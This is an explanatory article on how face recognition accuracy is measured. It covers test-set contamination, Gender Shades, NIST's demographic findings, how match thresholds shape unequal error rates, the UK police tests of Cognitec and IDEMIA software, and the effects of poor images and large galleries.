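Keeping a test set secret prevents developers from training on its exact photographs, but they can still train on other pictures of the same people, the main kind of overlap that Wu and colleagues found. For example, Guo and colleagues withheld the names of the 1,000 celebrities in MS-Celeb-1M's own test, but drew them from the same published list of a million people as the training data.

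NIST's main search tests have further protection from leaks because they use police mugshots, and few of the people in them are likely to appear in training sets of celebrity photos. This is less certain for developers who train on private data, because outsiders can't inspect it. Keeping a test set secret also doesn't help if it has too few people, but NIST's collection is large enough to avoid that problem.

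NIST's results also show that contamination can't explain all of the academic progress. Zhu and colleagues entered software trained on WebFace42M in NIST's one-to-one test and placed third among 430 entries. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software failed to match 0.34% of same-person pairs in visa photographs and 0.88% in border photographs.

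## What did average accuracy hide about different groups of people?

Most of the error rates so far are averages over everyone in a test. An average can be low while the rate for one group is high, especially when the test includes few people from that group. The public face collections of the mid-2010s included few people from some groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that Labeled Faces in the Wild was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. It also found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a forerunner of IJB-C, although IJB-A's makers had aimed for geographic diversity.

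### A test of guessing gender

The two researchers built a more even test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and the range of skin colour across them. A dermatologist placed each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. Of the four groups by sex and skin type, darker women were the smallest, at 21.3% of the set, and lighter men were the largest, at 30.3%.

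In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" ran the portraits through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
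| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of nearly 35% is very poor. A less balanced test would have made the same software look better. With IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, if each group's error rate had stayed the same.

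The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker people. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. On the South African portraits, Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. Skin colour itself may still not be the cause. The researchers suggest that the training data may have lacked face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people.

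### Gender classification is not face recognition

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited Gender Shades and a similar study as evidence against face recognition, although neither had tested it. Both studies tested gender classifiers, which assign a single photograph one of the labels their developers fixed in advance, whereas face recognition software has no such labels.

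A 35% error rate at guessing gender does not mean that a police search misidentifies 35% of Black women, and nobody can convert it into a false match rate. The set of portraits was also too small to measure that rate for large searches. About 270 darker-skinned women form only about 36,000 distinct pairs. Under the rule of ten, that is enough to measure a false match rate of one in 3,600, but large searches need far lower rates.

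Buolamwini and Gebru introduced their study with police use of face recognition, though they did not claim to test recognition and listed it as future work. They had some reason to bring up police use, because earlier research they cited had found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

### What NIST found in 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka measured such differences in recognition itself. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, pictures from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the team used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

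False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100. On the good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were usually two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians.

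Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, reversing part of this pattern. This suggests the faces in the training data matter, although the team did not test for causes.

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups had the highest and lowest rates depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates, while Asians and American Indians had the highest. The team warned that this might reflect the time between photographs rather than race. In border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Mugshot studios follow a standard set-up designed to give good pictures of people of all races, but border photographs are taken in a hurry and often fall short of that standard.

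Some search algorithms from six developers, including IDEMIA and NEC, were an exception: the team could detect no difference in their false positives between groups. On many measures, one of the NEC algorithms was also the most accurate that NIST had tested. All six developers' algorithms keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) roughly constant as the gallery grows. One-to-one software can't adjust its scores to a gallery because it doesn't have one.

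### How one threshold gives unequal error rates

A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because it can't adjust it for the person in the probe. If the software tends to give pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another, more of that group's scores will reach the threshold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pairs of strangers in group A score 0.20 on average and pairs in group B score 0.30. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The false match rates (FMR) are then:

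| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7 | 13.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 17 | 2.1 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 741 | 43 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 110 | 0.003 |

The average scores differ by 0.10 in every row, but as the threshold becomes stricter, the ratio of the error rates rises from 7 to 110 and the gap in percentage points almost disappears. So a claim that one group has "43 times more false matches" is true only at a particular threshold. Real scores do not follow such neat curves, and if one group's scores are also more spread out, the group with more false matches at a lenient threshold can have fewer at a strict one.

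The same shift can also reduce misses. If two photographs of the same person score higher in group B too, fewer of these pairs fall below the threshold, so group B has fewer misses. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier study of American mugshots, led by the Florida Institute of Technology, that found more false matches and fewer misses for African Americans than for white people.

NIST gives an example in a guide that it updated in December 2025. It ran one algorithm at a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 16,000, or about twice the nominal rate. For Nigerian women over 65, it was one in 72, more than 400 times the nominal rate and more than 200 times the rate for the young Polish men.

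Academic studies often miss this effect because they set a separate threshold for each group to equalize false match rates, then compare only the misses. In the invented example, a tester could give both groups a false match rate of one in 31,600 by using a threshold of 0.60 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The results would look fair on false matches, but a real system would use 0.60 for everyone. Grother and colleagues therefore ask testers to report both error rates for each group at one fixed threshold.

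### How a small group disappears in the average

Suppose group B supplies 5% of the stranger comparisons in a test and group A the rest. At a threshold of 0.60, the overall false match rate is about one in 10,000. Group B's rate is 14 times the overall rate, so it accounts for 69% of the false matches.

If group B makes up 5% of the people and testers pair strangers at random, both faces come from group B in only 0.25% of pairs (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If pairs from different groups never falsely match, the overall false match rate is about one in 31,000, nearly the same as group A's.

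Real software behaves similarly. In a Department of Homeland Security study that Grother and colleagues describe, a leading commercial algorithm made about 100 times as many false matches when testers paired people of the same age, sex and race as when they paired people at random. A vendor that advertises a false match rate from random pairs is therefore reporting the result of an easy test, even for people in the majority. For its current tables on one-to-one software, NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

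A minority can have a higher error rate in a search even though fewer people in the gallery resemble them. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in ten million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. When the person searched for is not in the gallery, the search still returns a stranger about 18% of the time for a woman and 0.8% of the time for a man.

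### Two readings of the 2019 report

The face recognition industry welcomed NIST's findings. The trade group Security Industry Association (2020) concluded that the technology worked far better across racial groups than most reports had suggested. It noted that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group, and argued that the ratio between groups can be large even when both rates are very small, such as 0.025% and 0.1%. The association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* also stressed that six suppliers had undetectable differences between groups, and said that well-known US government systems already used some of the best software. *The Critics Were Wrong*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, added that most algorithms missed Black men less often than white men.

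The civil liberties site Privacy SOS called the differences in accuracy between groups "significant, not minor". It said that most algorithms did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces and were biased against women, the elderly and children.

Both sides had real findings to cite, but the industry looked at the gap in percentage points and its critics looked at the ratio. The small percentages are reassuring for a passport gate, where the software makes one comparison, but much less so for a search, where it makes many. With the association's own example rates, and a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the probe, the formula for FPIR gives a false positive in about 22% of non-mated searches at a false match rate of 0.025%, and in 63% at 0.1%. NIST makes the same point to people who respond "so what?" to its tiny false match rates. An operator can raise the threshold to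 reduce both rates, but as the invented example shows, this may increase the ratio between them.

The finding that the software misses Black men less often is also less reassuring than it sounds. In a search for a suspect, a miss mostly harms the investigation, not the person in the photograph. And if the software gives a group high similarity scores even when two photos show different people, the same fault produces both fewer misses and more false matches.

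Privacy SOS overgeneralized when it said that the scans worked best on middle-aged white men "across the board". The Chinese algorithms, the miss rates in mugshots and the six developers' search software are all exceptions. Grother and colleagues also refused to average results across algorithms, comparing such an average to one of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A police force uses one algorithm, so it needs the results for that algorithm.

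Neither reading applies directly to police searches that return a ranked list without a threshold, since their FPIR is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues say that the human reviewer's response is what matters in these searches. A difference between groups could still do harm if the strangers on one group's lists look more like true matches.

### The tables of 2025 and 2026

NIST returned to the subject in a 2022 draft report. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the differences between groups had shrunk as developers worked on them, but it was hard to say by how much. Much of the draft compared ways to summarise unequal error rates in one number.

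The choice of summary can make a gap look large or small. If three groups have a false match rate of one in a million and a fourth has a rate of 100 in a million, the ordinary average is about 26 in a million. The worst rate is only 3.9 times that average, partly because the worst group raises it. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together, is about 3.2 in a million, and the worst rate is 32 times that. An international standard from 2024 requires testers to report the worst rate as a multiple of the geometric mean, along with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. NIST's current tables include both measures beside each group's rate.

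For its search table, NIST uses a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs of 350,000 people, whom it divides by sex and four regions of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match, is 0.2% for Eastern European women. In one example that NIST highlights, the FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, which implies that roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women who aren't in the gallery return a stranger. In another, the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times the Eastern European rate. But one algorithm in the same table gives no group more than three times that rate, so a gap of 200 times is avoidable.

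The size of each gap depends partly on who is in the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. NIST's rough correction divides each group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery. This reduces the gap for East Asian women from 200 times to about 60 and increases the gap for West African women from 19 times to about 50, so the two groups' results are much closer than they first appear. The correction ignores false matches between groups, which NIST finds are usually at least ten times rarer than those within a group, and it does not work for software that adjusts its scores to the gallery.

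NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, uses different thresholds for the two kinds of error in its one-to-one results. The false match rates for each group use a threshold with an overall false match rate of three in 100,000, while the false non-match rates use a stricter one, with an overall rate of one in 100,000. The two tables also use different photographs. Each table can show which algorithms treat groups more equally on one kind of error, but a buyer can't combine them to describe one system in use. Grother and colleagues had asked for that kind of description in 2019.

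Calls for reporting by group continue. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement*, argues that police forces should check both false positives and false negatives for every group, even when they can't inspect a vendor's software. The argument is sound, but its new evidence comes from an unnamed classifier that is only 75% accurate and whose false positive rate ranges from 20% to 35% across racial groups. Quoting those figures as error rates for police face recognition would repeat the confusion that followed Gender Shades.

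NIST reported in late 2025 that the leading algorithms are very accurate and work increasingly well on poor photographs, but generally still make more errors on some groups than others. Some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019. Better cameras alone would not fix the other developers' algorithms, because the large differences in false positives appear even with good portraits. Poor photographs might make those differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked out which.

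It advises buyers to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate instead of relying on a vendor's recommendation, which may come from tests on a different mix of people. In the invented example, a buyer who wanted no more than one false match in 31,600 for either group would have to raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. Group A would then have far fewer false matches than the buyer's limit allows, but the system would miss more people in both groups. The buyer would also have to measure the gap between the groups again, since the ratio found at 0.60 would not apply at 0.70.

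## How does the choice of match threshold change the results?

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. With the threshold left at Amazon's default of 80%, the software matched 28 members to somebody else's mugshot. By the ACLU's count, nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who held about 20% of the seats.

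Twenty-eight false matches among 535 members is a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 5%. The 80% threshold was a similarity score, not a probability. By the formula for gallery searches, this setting produced about one false match per 465,000 comparisons, which was enough to falsely match one member in 19.

Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was suitable for recognising things like chairs and hot dogs, and that police should use 99%. It ran a similar search at 99% against 850,000 faces from an academic collection and reported no false matches. A larger gallery should have produced more false matches, so the threshold made a great difference, although the two galleries also held different kinds of photographs. But counting false matches doesn't measure how many correct matches a 99% threshold would lose.

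Amazon's advice did not determine what police did. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the best-known police user of Rekognition, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its officers saw the five most similar faces, whatever their scores. Neither the ACLU's result at 80% nor Amazon's at 99% therefore reflected how this office used the software, though one office is weak evidence about American police in general.

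### Testing the UK's police software

The evidence from the UK is much better, because an independent laboratory has tested the algorithm the police use at several thresholds. British forces share a Police National Database, which includes custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they search about 19 million of these images roughly 25,000 times a month, using software from the German company Cognitec.

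The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reused photographs from 2022 of 401 volunteers to test this software, and the government published the test in December 2025. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Each had posed for custody-style pictures and for others taken with a smartphone and an ordinary camera, and all but one had also taken selfies. NPL put one custody-style picture of each volunteer into a gallery with about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

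It then ran 3,513 mated searches and 3,914 non-mated searches, which left the volunteer's own picture out of the gallery. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the mated searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the last, the software could not process the photograph. Results looked odd for 28 photographs, and in those cases the testers could mark the position of the eyes by hand and search again, as police operators can.

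The table shows NPL's results when it applied a threshold. The second column gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR), and the others give false positive identification rates (FPIRs).

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
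| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the share of people in the gallery whom the software finds (the TPIR) by only 0.8 percentage points, but multiplies the false positives by 12. Someone who quoted only the TPIR could describe the software as at least 99% accurate at three of these settings, even though it returned a stranger in 2.7% to 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the gallery, depending on the setting.

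The threshold also determines which group has the worst results. The software gives strangers in some groups higher scores than in others, so at 0.80 the FPIR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 no group had any false positives, but the software found only 83.0% of the Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 90.5% of the white men and 99.0% of the Asian men.

NPL found that the gap in false positives between white volunteers and the others was far too large to be due to chance, but the test is too small to measure the largest ratios precisely. If each group had its share of the photographs, white volunteers account for about 1,600 of the non-mated searches, so a rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false positive. If there had been two, or none, the ratio between Black and white people would have been very different.

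NPL also estimated who would be the top wrong candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. Black women make up only 1% of the arrests NPL used, but they would be 4% of these candidates with no threshold and 9% at 0.70. The number of Black women affected would still fall, because only 13% of non-mated searches would return anyone at 0.70. In 1,000 such searches, a Black woman would come first about 40 times with no threshold and about 12 times at 0.70. These figures are only a guide, because the test gallery held equal numbers of each group and the real database doesn't.

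Police searches are also harder than NPL's test. Volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses in some pictures, but the photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers retook any that were blurred. The real gallery is also about 100 times larger. The parliamentary research office POST puts it at over 16.5 million facial records, a little below the Home Office's figure. If the formula for gallery searches holds for this software, the FPIR of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly 20% with 19 million images. The FPIR of zero at 0.90 is also uncertain, since a system with a true rate of one in 1,300 could produce no false positives in 3,914 searches.

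### The higher threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

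The council accepted that the higher threshold had greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but objected to the "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces had complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

These figures don't show how many correct identifications the police lost. In every 1,000 searches, 560 returned somebody at the lower threshold and 140 at the higher one. The 420 searches that now returned nobody may have produced many good leads at the lower threshold, because a poor photograph can get a low score even against the right person. Or most of them may have returned only strangers, in which case the higher threshold spared officers a lot of wasted checking. To find out, the council would have needed to identify the people in a sample of those photographs.

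The Home Office defends the system by pointing to the checks that follow a search. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police are supposed to find other evidence before acting. The Home Office regards the results as intelligence, not evidence, and noted that police had reissued their training and guidance after the test.

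A lower threshold is defensible here because a miss may leave a serious crime unsolved, while a wrong candidate does little harm if the operator rejects it. With live cameras, by contrast, an alert can lead officers to stop a passer-by within seconds. But the case for a lower threshold depends on operators reliably rejecting wrong candidates, and NPL's test did not include their judgement.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents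 the elected officials who oversee police forces, attributed the lack of known harm to luck rather than design, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

Outside regulators had no chance to weigh the two sides. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed the Home Office and police had not told it about the bias earlier, despite their regular contact.

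### What threshold do police use now?

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office stated in its summary of the test that, at the setting police use, the software would return the right person in "over 99%" of searches where that person was in the gallery. In NPL's table, the TPIR is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher only at lower thresholds, so the police setting is probably no higher than about 0.80.

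Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 raised the false positive identification rate from 2.7% to 13.1% overall, and from 9.9% to 38.5% for Black women. The Home Office reported its 99% figure without a false positive rate. It wrote only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly.

More recent figures also point to a lenient setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites police inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, or about 24,000 a month. That is close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so most of the searches probably used it. Of all the searches, 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% from before the threshold was briefly raised,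 though the inspectors may have counted differently from the police chiefs.

### A replacement with a perfect score

Police could reduce false positives without losing as many leads if they had better software. They use version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, while the current version is 5.9. After the test, a Cognitec marketing manager told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). NPL tested only version 5.5.

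The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from IDEMIA, which has often led NIST's rankings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and numbers of searches. The software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 mated searches. IDEMIA uses a different scale for its scores. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between the two would have found everyone and returned no strangers, so no group could have done worse than another.

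Outside that range, errors and differences between groups appear. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 95.0% of people overall but only 90.2% of Black women, compared with 95.3% of Black men. At 2,212 it found everyone but had an FPIR of 2.0%, which is close enough to Cognitec's 2.7% at 0.80 for a comparison of how each spreads its false positives:

| Group | Cognitec FPIR at 0.80 | IDEMIA FPIR at 2,212 |
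|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

IDEMIA's false positives are spread much more evenly, so its advantage does not come only from a well-chosen threshold. The remaining differences at 2,212 were not statistically significant, but a test with 401 volunteers could miss real differences of that size.

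A perfect score also means that the test was too easy to reveal the software's limits. With blurred photographs, some correct matches would probably score below 3,981, and in a gallery 100 times larger, some strangers would probably score above 3,051. The gap between those scores could then close, leaving no threshold free of errors. A Home Office spokesperson nevertheless told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test is more careful, claiming only that performance does not differ significantly between groups at some settings.

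It is not clear whether IDEMIA's software had replaced Cognitec's by late 2026. The Home Office planned to test it in operation early that year and expected police to start using it before the year ended. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November the police inspectorate HMICFRS found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but it does not name the algorithm. Police may still have been using Cognitec's software when the inspectors did their work, or they may have been using IDEMIA's on harder photographs or at a threshold outside the range in which NPL found it to be perfect.

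Police will still be able to change the threshold after they switch. The Home Office intends to base the initial settings on NPL's results and other evidence, but leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy". If poor photographs produce few results at a threshold of 3,500, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had in 2024. NPL's figures of 100% and 0% describe the software at particular settings, and police choose settings partly for how many leads those settings produce.

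## What do poor images and larger databases do to accuracy?

NPL tested the British police software with sharp photographs and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the real one. A few months before the government published that test, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that face recognition tests in general use images that are too clean, galleries that are too small and people who are unrepresentative. They accepted that NIST's benchmarks are invaluable for tracking progress, but objected to using scores as high as 99.95% to predict how the software will do on a street.

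The complaint that the people tested are unrepresentative is only partly fair to NIST, which has reported error rates by sex, age and region of birth since 2019. The complaint is stronger for children. Canmetin and colleagues point out that the NPL evaluation behind the Metropolitan Police's live cameras had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger, and NIST has found higher false positive rates in children. Even if a test group mirrored the public, a small group's errors would barely affect the average, so testers need enough people from each group to report its results separately.

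### NIST's results on worse photographs

Canmetin and colleagues write that 14% of NIST's images now come from webcams, and that even these are easier than real surveillance pictures. The 14% matters little, because NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reported separate results for mugshots, side views, webcam pictures, border photographs and pictures from registered-traveller kiosks.

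With mugshots, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. Error rates were often above 20% with kiosk pictures, even for the more accurate algorithms. The kiosks were not designed for automatic face recognition, and the software was less accurate when the picture cut off part of the face or the traveller was looking down.

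Other kinds of pictures fall in between. In NIST's 2013 test, searches with webcam pictures failed about three times as often as searches with better images. The academic software trained on WebFace42M missed 2.6 times as many same-person pairs in border photographs as in visa photographs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) reports that several algorithms now rank the right person first in about 95% of searches that compare a side view with 1.6 million frontal mugshots. The miss rate of about 5% is still about 20 times the best rate for frontal pictures in 2018, on a gallery of the same size.

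Klare, who works for the vendor ROC, also compared the ten best recent one-to-one algorithms with the ten best that were more than three years old. The recent ones made about as many errors on mugshots, but about a quarter fewer on kiosk pictures, a third fewer on border photographs, and more than two-thirds fewer on faces turned by more than 45 degrees. He suggested that the remaining mugshot errors might come from twins, bad pictures or mistakes in NIST's own labels. No permanent benchmark of uncontrolled images existed, and he called for one, much as the critics did.

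Buyers can't rely on automatic quality scores to screen out difficult pictures. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reported that in tests by NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor score did not always predict a matching failure. Accuracy also depends on the camera, which Grother called "an influential variable" when NIST (2021) published a study of face recognition at airports. The study did not focus on cameras, and he advised officials to run further tests with their own equipment.

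### Faces in video

NIST has also tested face recognition on surveillance footage, which Canmetin and colleagues do not mention. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* tested algorithms from 2015 on footage of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras. NIST called video recognition "a difficult challenge" when it announced the results. It repeated the exercise with eleven developers in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, adding compressed, long-range and high-angle footage.

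Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the lowest miss rates from the two rounds:

| Scene | People in gallery | Footage | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
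| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The critics are right that faces are harder to recognize in footage than in portraits, but the best software has closed much of the gap. The television clips remained difficult because celebrities often turned their heads and the gallery pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions.

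These results need some caution. The arena's 3% came with about one false positive for every 40 minutes of footage, even with a gallery of only 480 people. The arena and concourse scenes each used just 50 actors, so a few unusual faces could change the result. NIST also left out people who try to avoid recognition. In a new test with long lenses and cooperative volunteers, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres, even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

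### Degrading one thing at a time

In real footage, blur, poor light and awkward angles often occur together. To separate their effects, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 artificial faces for *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* and altered their contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution in steps. ArcFace, an open-source model, then compared the altered faces with a gallery of 167 clean ones, using a threshold its developers recommend. Of every 167 altered faces, 83 had a counterpart in the gallery and 84 did not. The researchers repeated the experiment 256 times with different samples.

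Misses rose as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives generally peaked near the original quality, although low contrast or too much brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. The paper's discussion says that both kinds of error increase with degradation, which contradicts its false positive results.

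The fixed threshold explains why the two errors moved in opposite directions. Blur removes the details that identify a face, so the blurred picture gets lower scores against both its own original and strangers. As a result, fewer correct matches and fewer wrong ones reach the threshold. Cuellar and colleagues warn that false positives are therefore most likely when a picture looks ideal, which is also when investigators are least likely to doubt the result.

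Poor pictures are still risky in police searches. A search without a threshold always returns a ranked list of candidates, and blur makes the right person less likely to be on it. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, for example, followed a search with a poor surveillance image. If police lower the threshold to get more leads from bad pictures, more false matches will pass it.

The software made the most false positives for Black women in many of the conditions. As the pictures got worse, the groups differed less in false positives and more in misses.

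The experiment shows the direction of these effects better than their size. Each matching pair consisted of a generated picture and an altered copy of it, so the test left out the changes in age, expression and camera that separate two real photographs. This probably made misses too rare. But the researchers also made the software process pictures in which it could not detect a face, which probably made its results worse. They acknowledge that the generator may produce too narrow a range of faces and that they did not test combinations of faults.

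The small gallery is another limitation. According to the formula for gallery searches, a system that returns a false positive in one of every 100,000 searches of a gallery of 167 faces would return one in about every ten searches of a gallery of 1.67 million.

Cuellar and colleagues still regard face recognition as a useful investigative tool if authorities validate and regulate it. They argue that even in the worst conditions, and for the worst-affected groups, it is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods:

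| Method | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, good images | 0.06% | 0.0001% |
| Matching fingerprints | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Matching bullets or cartridge cases to a gun | 0.37% | 1.01% |

The face recognition figures come from NIST's one-to-one tests, so they don't establish how accurate the technology is with degraded images or in database searches. A false positive rate of 0.0001% means one false match per million comparisons. NIST often fixes the rate at this level in advance by setting the threshold, but it would be far too high for searching a large gallery. The researchers note that the studies behind these error rates have drawn methodological criticism.

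### Why larger galleries add few misses but many lookalikes

NIST's early evidence suggested that enlarging the gallery reduces accuracy only slightly. In the 2013 test, a tenfold increase from 160,000 to 1.6 million images multiplied the error rate by about 1.2. If each further tenfold increase had the same effect, a miss rate of 1% at 1.6 million would be about 1.7% at 1.6 billion. Grother and colleagues later found that up to 18 years of ageing added considerably more misses than enlarging the gallery from 640,000 to 12 million people.

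Misses grow slowly because a search without a threshold fails to rank the right person first only when a stranger scores higher than that person's own stored photograph. Suppose that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, as for group A in the earlier invented example:

| People in gallery | Typical highest score for a stranger | Average number of strangers scoring 0.70 or more |
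|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.0003 |
| 1 million | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | 290 |

Someone whose own photograph scores 0.90 will almost certainly rank first in all three galleries. If it scores only 0.60, perhaps because it is old or blurred, that person will usually rank first among 1,000 people but behind about 30 strangers among a million. With good photographs, most people's own scores are high, so a larger gallery moves few of them out of first place. With poor images, more people score low enough for strangers to rank above them.

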